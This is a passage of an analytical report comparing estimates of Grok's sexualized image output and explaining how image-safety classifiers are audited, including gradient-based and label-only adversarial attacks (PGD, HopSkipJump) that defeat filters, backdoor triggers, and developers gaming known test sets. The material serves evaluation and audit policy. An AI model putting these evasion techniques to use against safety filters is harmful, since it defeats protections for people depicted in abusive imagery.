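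These intervals assume random samples. The Center drew its pictures at random from the 4.6 million. Bouchaud applied no content filter but describes the collection only as "not exhaustive", so the way the pictures were gathered could have biased the result, and the intervals don't account for that.

### Definition, period and judge

Conger and colleagues counted only women, which is the clearest difference in definition. In Bouchaud's sample, 81% of the people in minimal attire were women, so pictures of women in minimal attire made up about 43% of the total. That is close to the Times figure of at least 41%, but the agreement may be partly luck, because the two samples share only one day and "minimal attire" is not the same as "sexual".

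If women also made up 81% of the Center's sexualized pictures, sexualized pictures of women would be about 53% of its sample. Counting only women would then explain about half of the 24-point gap between the Center and the Times. Different rules for swimwear probably explain some of the rest. The Center counted any photorealistic person in a swimsuit, while the Times counted a woman in a swimsuit only if its second model labeled the picture sexual.

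The difference in dates explains little of the gap between those two. The Center's extrapolated totals imply about 4.62 million pictures, of which about 4.4 million date from the nine days the Times covered. Even if every picture from the other two days had been sexualized, the Center's share for those nine days would still be about 63%.

The sampling dates could matter more for Bouchaud's figure. According to Conger and colleagues, Grok posted 311,762 pictures in the nine days before 31 December and 14 times as many in the next nine. Six of Bouchaud's eight days fall before that jump. If the share of sexualized pictures rose with the number of pictures, an earlier sample would give a lower figure. Bouchaud reports only one share for all eight days, so nobody can check this from the published results.

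A fourth count, by the researcher Genevieve Oh, put the sexualized share at 85%, TechSpot reported. Bloomberg Law's *Musk’s Grok AI Generated Thousands of Undressed Images Per Hour* (2026) reported that Oh also analysed a single 24-hour period and found about 6,700 suggestive or "nudifying" pictures an hour. Oh's share is the highest of the four, but the hourly count is well below the Center's average of about 11,400, so a share can't be turned into a number of pictures without knowing the total it was taken from.

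Errors by the judge models probably widened the gap too, though the reports don't show by how much. The Times counted a picture only if both models returned yes, so a miss by either one excluded it. Suppose the first model detected 95% of the women and the second detected 80% of the sexual pictures. If their errors were independent and neither produced false positives, a true share of 54% would be measured as 41%. These error rates are invented, but they show why a figure from two models in sequence is best read as a minimum, which is how Conger and colleagues present it.

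Gemini may also have refused to assess some pictures, as a related model did in the emotion study described earlier. Bouchaud gives no count of refusals. If Gemini had refused 5% of the pictures and the analysis had left them out, the true share of sexualized pictures could be from 50% to 55%. For the true share to be 65%, Gemini would have had to refuse about a quarter of the pictures, and all of those would have had to be sexualized.

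Bouchaud reports that a manual check of 100 pictures confirmed the fractions. If 53 of the 100 showed minimal attire, the Wilson interval runs from 43% to 63%, so the check would have caught a large error but not one of five percentage points. As with flip rates, totals can match because errors cancel out, so publishing how often the person and the model labeled the same picture differently would be more informative.

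The three groups could separate these effects by exchanging pictures. If people labelled 1,000 of the Center's pictures under each of the three definitions, the differences between their labels would show the effect of definition alone. Running all three judges on the same pictures would show how often each judge's answers differ from the human labels.

### What an F1 of 95% leaves open

The correction described in the previous section needs the judge's sensitivity and specificity, and an F1 score doesn't determine either. Suppose the Center for Countering Digital Hate had checked its tool on 500 sexualized pictures and 500 others. Both of these invented tools would score 95%:

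| | Tool A | Tool B |
|---|---|---|
| Sexualized pictures found, of 500 | 495 | 455 |
| Other pictures wrongly flagged, of 500 | 47 | 3 |
| Sensitivity | 99.0% | 91.0% |
| Specificity | 90.6% | 99.4% |
| F1 | 95.0% | 95.0% |
| True share if the tool flags 65% | 62% | 71% |

Tool A flags too many pictures and tool B flags too few, so the correction would lower the Center's figure with tool A and raise it with tool B.

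If the Center measured the F1 on a random sample of the same pictures, the score does limit the true share of sexualized pictures. With 65% of the pictures flagged and an F1 of 95%, the true share would be between 59% (if the tool misses nothing) and 72% (if it never flags wrongly). The tool's mistakes alone then couldn't explain the gap between 65% and Bouchaud's 53%. These limits wouldn't hold if the Center tested the tool on a different mix of pictures, because F1 depends on how common sexualized pictures are in the sample.

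### The pictures judged to show children

In a sample of 20,000 pictures, the Center for Countering Digital Hate found 101 sexualized ones that appeared to show children, and extrapolated this to 23,338 on X. The Wilson interval for that proportion, scaled up the same way, runs from about 19,000 to 28,000. Each picture in the sample represents about 231 on X, so ten labelling mistakes in the same direction would change the estimate by about 2,300.

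Human review matters most for a count this small, because even a low rate of wrong flags could produce more false cases than real ones. If a model wrongly flagged 1% of the other 19,899 pictures, it would add 199 false cases to the 101 real ones, and the extrapolated total would be about 69,000. The same 199 mistakes would change the overall figure of 65% by only one point. The Center used AI to help find the 101 pictures, then had people confirm that each person was clearly under 18.

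But the review can't remove verification bias. If the AI-assisted step had found only half of the relevant pictures, the true total would be about 47,000, well outside the interval. Looking for the missed pictures would raise the legal problems described earlier, and the Center says it took steps to avoid viewing abuse material.

Bouchaud's figures show how much the second step can change the result. Gemini classified 2% of the pictures, or about 400, as showing someone aged 18 or younger. A manual check of those pictures found 30 of girls or young women in minimal attire, or 0.15% of the whole sample. Quoting the 2% as the share of sexualized children would therefore overstate the finding by a factor of about 13. The Center's share, 0.5%, is more than three times the 0.15%, and its broader definition, later dates and different first step could all have contributed to the difference.

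Elon Musk, who controls both X and xAI, said he had seen "literally zero" underage nude images, according to The Quint. The Center's count includes images of people in swimwear and underwear, so his statement doesn't contradict it.

### The refusals that nobody could see

All three percentages have published pictures as their denominator. A false negative rate would need the number of unsafe pictures that Grok's safeguards stopped as well. If U is the number of unsafe pictures posted, S the number of other pictures posted, and B the number of unsafe pictures stopped, then

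published share = U/(U + S), but false negative rate = U/(U + B)

If every sexualized picture counts as unsafe, the Center's estimates put U at about 3.0 million and S at about 1.6 million. They don't include a value for B.

| Unsafe pictures stopped (B) | Published share | False negative rate |
|---|---|---|
| None | 65% | 100% |
| 1 million | 65% | 75% |
| 27 million | 65% | 10% |

The last row is hard to believe, but the published pictures alone can't rule it out. Some sexualized pictures may also not have broken any rule. The Center didn't analyse the prompts, so it could not tell whether the person pictured had consented or whether the original photograph was already sexualized.

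The missing denominator also makes it hard to tell whether a safeguard has improved. AI Forensics' *AI-generated Image Abuse* (2026) reports that the share of pictures with people in minimal attire fell from about half to below 10% by 13–14 January. If the number of other pictures stayed the same, Grok posted about 90% fewer pictures of this kind. Either a filter that blocked 90% of them or a 90% drop in requests for them would have that effect.

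After X limited image generation to paying subscribers on 9 January, verified users went from making 22% of generations to virtually all of them. *Grok generated around three million sexualised images this month, according to research* (Gilmour, 2026) reports that X then announced on 14 January that Grok would no longer edit pictures of real people to show them in revealing clothing. AI Forensics reasonably takes the fall as a sign that X had added some safeguards, but the figures can't separate the effect of those safeguards from that of the paywall.

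One of the Center's numbers is closer to a miss rate, because its denominator consists of pictures that people had confirmed as unsafe. Of the 101 pictures judged to show children, 29 (29%, interval 21% to 38%) were still available in posts on X on 15 January. This number measures removal after at least a week, including removal by the users themselves, rather than the performance of the filter that should have stopped the pictures at the start. Engadget's *Grok generated an estimated 3 million sexualized images* adds that pictures could still be reached through their direct addresses after the posts had gone, so the result also depends on what counts as removed.

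### Retests that started from requests

Testers who send the requests themselves know how many were sent, so they can calculate a failure rate. The Irish Examiner's *Grok still produces sexualized images* describes how nine Reuters reporters did this with photographs of themselves and each other. They told the Grok chatbot that the people pictured had not consented. Grok produced sexualized pictures for 45 of 55 requests in mid-January and 29 of 43 in late January. ChatGPT, Gemini and Llama declined all identical or near-identical requests.

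The success rate for these requests fell from 82% (Wilson interval 70% to 90%) to 67% (53% to 80%), but the intervals overlap, and a difference this large would arise by chance about one time in ten. Grok called the request inappropriate in only seven of the 24 failures. In others it didn't respond, gave a generic error or showed a different person. Its safeguards therefore stopped between 7% and 24% of the 98 requests, depending on how many of the other 17 failures were refusals.

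A later, much larger study also began with published pictures. *@Grok Put Her in a Bunny Suit* (Fontana, Rahimzadeh and Zannettou, 2026) collected about 2 million public conversations with Grok between 19 February and 27 March, after X had introduced its restrictions. Grok had generated pictures in 51,477 of them, and the researchers could retrieve pictures from 50,041. An open model, Qwen3.5, flagged 2,643 conversations, and a human reviewer confirmed 1,526, or 3.05% of the 50,041. Excluding the 57 in which users presented themselves as the person pictured lowers the rate to 2.94%.

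These figures can't be compared with the Center's 65% to measure the effect of the restrictions, because Fontana and colleagues counted a conversation only if the user had explicitly asked for an intimate picture of a real person and Grok had complied. The human review alone cut the count by 42%.

The true share may also be higher than 3%. Pictures are missing from 1,436 conversations, nearly as many as the confirmed cases, and users or moderators may have deleted the worst pictures first. If all of these conversations had qualified, the share would be 5.8%. The number of cases the model missed is also uncertain. Fontana and colleagues report a recall of about 98%, but they measured it on 100 flagged and 100 unflagged conversations, without weighting them. That recall suggests roughly one miss among the 100 unflagged conversations, each of which represents about 470 in the full set, so one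 real miss would raise the estimate to about 4%.

The same collection could help with the missing refusals, because the conversations without a generated picture should include requests that Grok declined in writing, though not those it ignored. Conger and colleagues found that after the January restrictions, Grok largely ignored requests to put women in bikinis, so a count of written refusals would still be too low.

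Later investigations found that the safeguards still failed at times, but did not measure how often. IBTimes UK's *Grok Continues Hosting Sexualised Deepfakes of Famous Women Months After xAI Pledge* (2026) describes pictures that WIRED found in June. Hutchinson's *X continues to host CSAM content* (2026) describes findings from the Canadian Centre for Child Protection in September.

The companies' public replies don't include the missing number either. X and xAI did not respond to the Times, and xAI answered Reuters with "Legacy Media Lies". *Elon Musk Trained Grok Users to Expect Sexual Deepfakes* (Novak, 2026) reports that xAI called Grok a "neutral tool, subject to user control" in a July lawsuit against a user. X also rejected Fontana and colleagues' request for research access under the EU's Digital Services Act. The European Commission has more power to get the data. It ordered X to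 keep all internal documents and data about Grok until the end of 2026. If those include logs of refused requests, investigators could calculate the rate that outsiders could not.

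## What does white-box testing find that yes-or-no testing misses?

White-box testing can find small changes to a picture that make a classifier fail, even if the classifier is right about nearly every picture in a random sample. In UnsafeBench, random noise changed at most about 0.1% of the five conventional classifiers' correct decisions. When Qu and colleagues used the classifiers' gradients to choose changes no larger than that noise, the best of their three methods reversed more than 99% of the decisions. Labels from a random sample are still enough to estimate an average failure rate.

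### Average failure and worst-case failure

The false negative rate is an average over many pictures, whereas worst-case failure concerns a single picture and all the versions close to it. A classifier is robust at a picture if it answers correctly for every version in which no pixel value has changed by more than a small limit, ε. Robust accuracy is the share of pictures at which the classifier is robust. Testers can't check every version, so they report the share of pictures for which a search found no mistake.

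A classifier could miss only 1% of unsafe pictures, and yet for each picture it catches, there could be an altered copy within ε that it misses. Random testing would not reveal this. If the classifier correctly labels 10,000 randomly altered copies of a picture, then by the rule of three, at most about 0.03% of such alterations cause a mistake. Someone trying to get past the filter needs only one of these, and a picture has so many possible alterations that 0.03% of them is still an enormous number.

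Whether the average failure rate or the worst case matters more depends on who sends the pictures. A researcher who filters a web collection mostly needs the average, but a website whose users try to get banned pictures through also needs to know the worst case.

### What the gradient adds

The gradient contains one number for each pixel value, which gives the rate at which the score changes as that value rises. If g₁, g₂ and so on are these numbers and δ₁, δ₂ and so on are small changes to the pixel values, then

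change in score ≈ g₁δ₁ + g₂δ₂ + …

If no pixel value may change by more than ε, the score falls most when every value moves by the full ε in whichever direction lowers the score. The total fall is then ε × (|g₁| + |g₂| + …).

Suppose a picture has 150,528 pixel values, the score's gradient for each is either 0.0002 or −0.0002, and ε is 0.01. Moving every value by ε in the direction that lowers the score reduces it by 0.30, which takes an unsafe picture from 0.95 to 0.65, below a threshold of 0.7. If each value moves up or down at random instead, nearly all the effects cancel and the score typically shifts by less than 0.001. The deliberate change has 388 times the typical effect of the random one, a ratio equal to the square root of the number of pixel values. A classifier can therefore be almost unaffected by random noise but still fail when someone makes a deliberate change of the same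 size.

Real networks don't respond this simply, so the approximation is good only for small steps. Most methods therefore take many steps and recalculate the gradient after each one.

### UnsafeBench's gradient test

Qu and colleagues used three published algorithms. FGSM takes a single step of the kind just described. PGD takes many smaller steps and pulls the picture back whenever a pixel has changed by more than the limit. At each step, DeepFool treats the boundary between the two decisions as flat and moves toward the nearest point on it. PGD and DeepFool could take up to 100 steps. The limit was 0.01 on a brightness scale from 0 to 1, or about 2.5 on a scale from 0 to 255.

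For each classifier, Qu and colleagues drew 500 pictures that it had labelled correctly, and repeated the draw three times. The vision-language models answer in words, and pushing them away from the right answer could produce irrelevant text, so the researchers pushed them towards the opposite verdict instead. The table gives the percentage of pictures that each classifier still labelled correctly afterwards.

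| Classifier | Real photographs: FGSM | PGD | DeepFool | AI-generated: FGSM | PGD | DeepFool |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Q16 | 49.7 | 0.2 | 17.0 | 31.3 | 0.1 | 11.5 |
| MultiHeaded | 70.7 | 0.1 | 32.1 | 47.4 | 0.1 | 15.7 |
| Stable Diffusion's safety checker | 60.3 | 0.0 | 4.7 | 35.3 | 0.0 | 6.9 |
| LAION's classifier | 60.3 | 0.1 | 42.3 | 45.1 | 0.0 | 32.5 |
| NudeNet | 10.5 | 0.0 | 9.2 | 7.6 | 0.3 | 8.2 |
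| LLaVA | 78.4 | 71.2 | 45.8 | 64.8 | 58.7 | 46.9 |
| InstructBLIP | 62.1 | 47.2 | 16.3 | 64.8 | 56.5 | 32.4 |

PGD defeated all five conventional classifiers almost completely. The averages published by Qu and colleagues make the classifiers look much more robust because they include results for random noise and weaker algorithms. LAION's classifier has an average robust accuracy of 50.7% on real photographs, although PGD reversed all but 0.1% of its decisions. The lowest figure in each row is the appropriate worst-case measure.

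Qu and colleagues conclude that most of the classifiers are easier to mislead with AI-generated pictures. They also found that four conventional classifiers tended to be less confident about those pictures, which suggests that the pictures lie closer to the decision boundary. FGSM shows the difference clearly for the conventional classifiers. PGD doesn't, because it fooled them on almost every picture of both kinds. The two kinds of picture therefore differ in how much effort it takes to cause a mistake.

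The results for the two vision-language models are less certain. On real photographs, LLaVA kept 45.8% of its correct answers under DeepFool and 71.2% under PGD. Both algorithms had the same limit, so PGD could in principle have made the changes that DeepFool found. It evidently missed many of them, and both may have missed others. LLaVA's true robust accuracy is probably no higher than about 46% and could be far lower.

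GPT-4V, the most accurate classifier in the benchmark, is missing from the table because Qu and colleagues had no access to its gradients. The test therefore can't show whether the classifier that did best on ordinary pictures was also the hardest to mislead.

### Finding the boundary with labels alone

Yes-or-no labels contain some of the information that white-box testing reveals, but extracting it takes many queries. The decision boundary is the set of pictures whose score exactly equals the threshold. The distance from a picture to the nearest point on this boundary is the size of the smallest change that can reverse the classifier's decision.

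Bisection finds one point on the boundary. The tester starts with a flagged picture and an unflagged one and submits a half-and-half blend. If the blend is flagged, the decision must change somewhere between the blend and the unflagged picture. If it isn't, the decision must change between the blend and the flagged picture. The tester repeats this on the remaining interval, halving it with each query. If the two pictures are 100 units apart, ten queries locate a crossing to within 0.1.

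This gives the distance along one line only, and the boundary may be much closer in another direction. Random probing helps to find such a direction. Near the boundary, tiny random changes get different labels depending on which side they land on. If u is the direction of a random change and s is +1 or −1 according to its label, then the average over B probes,

(s₁u₁ + s₂u₂ + … + s_B u_B)/B

points roughly along the gradient. Chen, Jordan and Wainwright (2019), in *HopSkipJumpAttack*, proved that at the boundary this average points in the right direction, apart from random variation, as the changes become very small.

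The random variation is large, because a picture has so many dimensions. Xu, Cheng and colleagues (2025), in *Improving the Convergence Rate of Ray Search Optimization for Query-Efficient Hard-Label Attacks*, derive its size for probes at right angles to each other. With q probes and d pixel values, the cosine of the angle between the estimate and the true gradient satisfies

average of cosine² = [1 + 2(q − 1)/π]/d

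A tester who sees only yes-or-no answers can estimate the gradient from repeated probes. For a picture with 150,528 pixel values, the cosine between the estimate and the true gradient is typically only 0.02 after 100 probes and 0.21 after 10,000, where 1 would be a perfect match. A tester with white-box access can compute the gradient itself with one forward and one backward pass through the network.

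Both techniques also depend on the classifier giving consistent answers. If each of the ten answers in a bisection had a 5% chance of being wrong, 40% of bisections would include at least one wrong answer, which would send the search into the wrong half.

### What the missing gradient costs

Researchers have compared white-box and yes-or-no testing on public object-recognition models, where a mistake means naming the wrong object. *Decision-Based Adversarial Attacks* (Brendel, Rauber and Bethge, 2017) introduced the Boundary Attack, which starts from a picture the model already gets wrong and moves it at random towards the original, keeping only the moves that preserve the mistake. On three ImageNet models, the median distance between its final picture and the original was 12% to 24% larger than DeepFool's but smaller than that of the Carlini-Wagner method, another gradient-based search.

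Testing with labels alone therefore gave nearly the same answer, but it took far more passes through the model. For ResNet-50, one of the models tested, DeepFool needed about seven forward and 37 backward passes per picture, while the Boundary Attack needed 1.2 million forward passes, each of which is a query. Brendel and colleagues point out that a tester who just wants a change too small to see can stop much earlier.

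HopSkipJump, which Chen and colleagues built on bisection and random probing, needs far fewer queries. They compared it with the Boundary Attack and Opt, another label-only method, on ResNet-50 with 100 ImageNet pictures. The first three columns of results give the median overall distance. The last column comes from a separate version of HopSkipJump that minimises the largest change to any pixel value, the quantity that UnsafeBench limited to 0.01.

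| Queries per picture | Boundary Attack | Opt | HopSkipJump | HopSkipJump, largest pixel change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 36.9 | 33.6 | 9.8 | 0.057 |
| 5,000 | 32.0 | 13.9 | 2.3 | 0.017 |
| 20,000 | 2.7 | 5.3 | 0.8 | 0.007 |

An overall distance of 2.3 corresponds to a typical change of about 1.5 brightness steps per pixel value, and 0.8 to about half a step. HopSkipJump needed somewhere between 5,000 and 20,000 queries per picture to get half the pictures under UnsafeBench's limit of 0.01.

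At 20,000 queries per picture, a test on 500 pictures takes 10 million queries, while PGD takes at most 50,000 steps. At GPT-4V's 2024 price, those queries would have cost about $200,000, whereas measuring the false negative rate on 400 unsafe pictures would have cost $8. A tester would also need the operator's consent, because such a test looks just like an attempt to defeat the filter. Chen and colleagues note that a service may treat many similar queries as fraud.

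The figures for a safety classifier could be higher or lower than those in the table, where any of the 999 wrong object names counted as a mistake. When Chen and colleagues required one particular wrong name, the median overall distance after 20,000 queries was 11.0 instead of 0.8. A yes-or-no classifier has only one wrong answer for each picture, but that answer may cover a very large share of all possible pictures, so neither figure is a reliable guide.

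Their comparison with gradient methods also favors label-only attacks more than it appears to. They report that HopSkipJump matched the Carlini-Wagner distance on ImageNet after 10,000 to 15,000 queries, but HopSkipJump could produce any wrong label, while Carlini-Wagner had to produce a particular one. When HopSkipJump also had to produce a particular label, it did not match Carlini-Wagner within 25,000 queries.

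### A distance found is only an upper bound

If a search finds a mistake at a distance of 5, the nearest mistake is at most 5 away, but a better search might find one at 1. A search that finds nothing sets no lower limit on the distance.

Xu and colleagues show how much the choice of label-only method can matter. They tested several methods on the same 1,000 ImageNet pictures and the same model (Inception-v4), with 10,000 queries per picture. The mean distance from the original picture to a misclassified version ranged from 3.05 for their best method to 14.19 for the worst. HopSkipJump, the leading method in 2019, reached 11.65. A tester who used only the worst method would have reported that mistakes were nearly five times as far away as the best method found them.

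Xu and colleagues' results for CLIP are more relevant to safety, because several image safety classifiers are built on it. They looked for mistakes within a fixed distance of each picture, which allowed a typical change of about eight brightness steps per pixel value. An older method, Sign-OPT, found a mistake for 19.4% of the pictures, while their best method found one for 78.8% with the same number of queries. A tester using Sign-OPT could have concluded that four out of five pictures were safe from such changes, when the true share was at most about one in five.

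Their best method used gradients from two open models, rather than from the model under test, to find promising directions. This works only to the extent that the open models resemble the one under test, so it helps a tester find mistakes, but finding none doesn't show that there are none.

White-box searches have the same limitation. PGD found no mistake for 71.2% of LLaVA's photographs, but DeepFool's results showed that mistakes could still exist. The guarantee from randomized smoothing rules out closer mistakes, but only for the voting classifier.

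### When gradients mislead

Tests that use only a classifier's labels sometimes find mistakes that gradient-based tests miss. A developer can, deliberately or by accident, make a network look robust to gradient-based tests by making its gradients useless.

Defensive distillation, a training method from 2016, is the best-known example. It trains the network with a setting that softens its scores, then removes that setting for normal use. Removing it multiplies the numbers used to compute the scores. If a score is 1/(1 + e^(−z)) and z is 5, the score is 0.993 and its slope is about 0.007, which is small but usable. Multiplying z by 100 brings the slope so close to zero that a computer rounds it to zero. The gradient then gives no direction to follow, although the boundary has not moved.

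According to Brendel and colleagues, distillation at first seemed to cut the success rate of gradient-based searches from nearly 100% to 0.5%. Other researchers then calculated the gradient from the numbers used to compute the scores, and the success rate returned to almost 100%. The Boundary Attack didn't need this change. On distilled networks, where FGSM failed completely, it found mistakes at a median distance only 8% larger than on ordinary networks for handwritten digits, and about 50% larger for small colour photographs.

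In *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018) examined nine defences accepted at a leading machine-learning conference. They found that seven relied on missing, random or otherwise misleading gradients, and they defeated six of these completely and one partly.

AutoAttack, a widely used set of four robustness tests that Croce and Hein published in 2020, contains three gradient-based searches and one, Square Attack, that uses no gradients. Square Attack tries random square patches of noise and keeps those that move the classifier's scores closer to a wrong answer. A tester who sees only yes-or-no labels has neither gradients nor scores, and so cannot run any of the four tests.

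For UnsafeBench, Qu and colleagues trained LLaVA further on the benchmark's pictures, and the new version kept 92.6% of its correct answers under PGD, a gradient-based attack. Such a large improvement is surprising, because they describe no training on deliberately altered pictures. The new model may be more robust, or its gradients may have become less informative. A search that uses only labels or scores could help settle the question, but the only gradient-free search in UnsafeBench was random noise.

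### The case against black-box audits

Casper and colleagues argue that an audit based only on inputs and outputs can't be rigorous. Their argument covers AI systems in general, and most of their examples involve language models, but each part of it has a counterpart for image filters.

White-box testing can find failures on inputs that nobody thought to test. The number of possible colour pictures of 224 by 224 pixels has more than 362,000 digits, so auditors have to guess which ones are relevant. They are unlikely to guess a backdoor, a hidden pattern that someone has trained the model to respond to. A classifier that passes any picture with a particular mark in one corner would have a normal false negative rate on a test set without that mark. White-box methods have a better chance of finding such a pattern, although they can miss it too.

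Outside testers also have trouble measuring each part of a system separately. In OpenAI's test of ChatGPT Images 2.0, 27 unsafe pictures got past both checks. An outsider who knew only that result would not know which check to repair, or that the image check alone had missed 87 unsafe pictures.

Developers can game a test they know about. Casper and colleagues warn that a developer could correct the answers on the test cases and leave the underlying flaw in place. A company could easily do this with an image filter by storing the fingerprints of a public test set with the right answers. Its measured failure rate would fall to zero without any improvement on new pictures. Even without cheating, a company that keeps adjusting its filter until it passes a known test will tend to fix the tested cases first.

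Explanations based on inputs and outputs are also unreliable. Changing parts of a picture and watching the decision can suggest the wrong cause, and Casper and colleagues cite research in which developers could exploit such methods to make a harmful decision look acceptable. Language models' stated reasons often don't match what produced the answer, so relying on the written reasoning of a prompted vision-language model is risky.

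With white-box access, an auditor can look for the cause inside the model. Casper and colleagues give the example of a language model that might adapt its answers to a user's politics. If an auditor can't tell conservative users from liberal ones using the model's activations, the model is unlikely to treat them differently. A similar test on an image classifier could check whether its activations distinguish women from men. If they do, that doesn't prove bias, since the classifier may not use the information. Casper and colleagues acknowledge that such tools are imperfect and that nobody has yet thoroughly analyzed a large model.

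### What the argument does and doesn't cover

The argument for white-box testing is strongest for finding rare, hidden or deliberately provoked failures and their causes, and much weaker for measuring average failure rates. Casper and colleagues say that no finite number of queries can guarantee anything about a black box without further assumptions. For an average rate, the assumption needed is that the sample is random. If a classifier misses 12 of 400 randomly chosen unsafe pictures, the 95% confidence interval for its miss rate is 1.7% to 5.2%, regardless of how the network works internally.

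When Google lobbied the European Union in 2021, it said there would always be better ways to verify an AI system's performance than direct access to source code, such as input/output auditing. Casper and colleagues call this claim unsubstantiated. It is reasonable if "performance" means the average on ordinary pictures, but UnsafeBench's PGD results are a clear counterexample if it means the worst case.

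Testing the deployed system also has advantages that white-box access can't replace. People use the whole product, which may resize pictures, combine several filters and apply a threshold that isn't in the model file. A change of two brightness steps that defeats the bare model might not survive recompression, and a model that looks good in isolation might perform badly with a poorly chosen threshold. Outsiders can often test a public product without asking the company for privileged access, as the counts of Grok's pictures showed. They can also send the same pictures to several competing services.

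White-box access doesn't prevent gaming by itself, because a company could give the auditors a better model than the one it has deployed. The auditors can check for this with label-only testing, by sending 3,000 randomly chosen private pictures to both models and comparing the decisions. If every decision matches, the rule of three implies with 95% confidence that the models disagree on no more than about 0.1% of such pictures. This works only if the classifier always gives the same answer for the same picture and the auditors process the pictures as the product does.

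Security is the main reason for companies to refuse white-box access. Someone who obtained a filter's weights could search for its mistakes on a private computer, with no limit on queries and without the operator noticing. UnsafeBench's results suggest that such a search would nearly always succeed against a conventional classifier. Casper and colleagues consider the risk manageable. They argue that, under proper controls, auditors need not be more likely to leak a model than the developer's own employees, who already have access and may later work for a competitor.

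They also say companies have other reasons to limit access, since an audit could expose poor performance and create legal liability. They warn that a weak audit can be worse than none if it gives the public or a regulator unjustified confidence.

### Between labels and full access

A company can give testers more than a label without handing over the weights. Returning scores would help testers most for the least effort. With scores, a tester can draw the ROC curve and find borderline pictures for a stratified sample. But scores also help attackers. According to *Random Logit Scaling* (2026), the strongest score-based searches need only dozens of queries to find a mistake, compared with thousands for searches that use labels. A company could reduce this risk by giving scores only to approved testers, or by releasing them after the test for a fixed list of pictures.

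It is even easier for the operator to keep a fixed, dated copy of the classifier available. A tester can then repeat a measurement and know that any difference comes from the test. Boundary searches need this because they use thousands of queries on one picture, and the results would be meaningless if the classifier changed halfway through.

An outsider can measure the image check's own false negative rate if the operator lets them send pictures directly to it, without going through the check on the request. The outsider still sees only labels, so this access reveals no more about the model's internals than the product does. It does make the image check easier to probe, so an operator would probably want to restrict this access to approved accounts.

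For gradient tests, Casper and colleagues propose research interfaces that run an auditor's code on the model without releasing its weights. In one version, the auditor develops the test on a mock model and mock data, then submits it to run on the real ones. For an image safety test, the company could run PGD and a gradient-free search on the auditor's pictures and return the robust accuracy, but not the altered pictures or the gradients. Such a test could have provided the robust accuracy figure that UnsafeBench lacks for GPT-4V.

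Such an interface must be designed carefully. Casper and colleagues note that sharing a small part of the weights is unlikely to be dangerous, but some intermediate results could let someone reconstruct much more. They suggest a procedure that lets a developer object to a request and have a third party settle the dispute.

The other possibility is supervised access on site, where auditors use the company's computers in a secure room. Casper and colleagues compare this to inspections by the International Atomic Energy Agency, which employs over 300 inspectors from about 80 countries to visit nuclear facilities. Confidentiality agreements and rules on conflicts of interest, as in financial auditing, would add legal protection. On-site work is expensive, but auditors can follow up an unexpected result immediately. Auditing a filter that detects child sexual abuse material would still require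 a custodian with the legal right to hold the test pictures.

### Who has access now

Casper and colleagues wrote in 2024 that, as far as the public knew, outside evaluators of the leading AI systems had worked with black-box access and limited documentation. Anthropic and OpenAI announced closer access for some outside evaluators in October and November 2026, but neither arrangement appears to cover the filters on uploaded and generated pictures. The companies could add these filters to such agreements, and evaluators would then need labelled pictures as well as access.

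Since 2 August 2026, the EU's AI Act has allowed the European Commission to evaluate general-purpose AI models without a company's invitation. The Commission can also restrict the models' access to the market and fine providers up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, as The Next Web reported that month. Under Article 92, it can request access to a model through an interface or other technical means, including source code.

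Whether this power covers an image filter depends on how the filter works. A small network that only detects nudity is not a general-purpose model, so the Commission could not use the power to examine that network by itself. A large multimodal model that a company prompts to act as a filter probably is a general-purpose model. An image generator may also qualify, but it is less clear whether an evaluation of the generator would extend to a separate classifier that checks its output. For filters on very large social networks, the Digital Services Act is a more direct route, because it lets Commission inspectors demand access to a platform's algorithms and an explanation of how they work.
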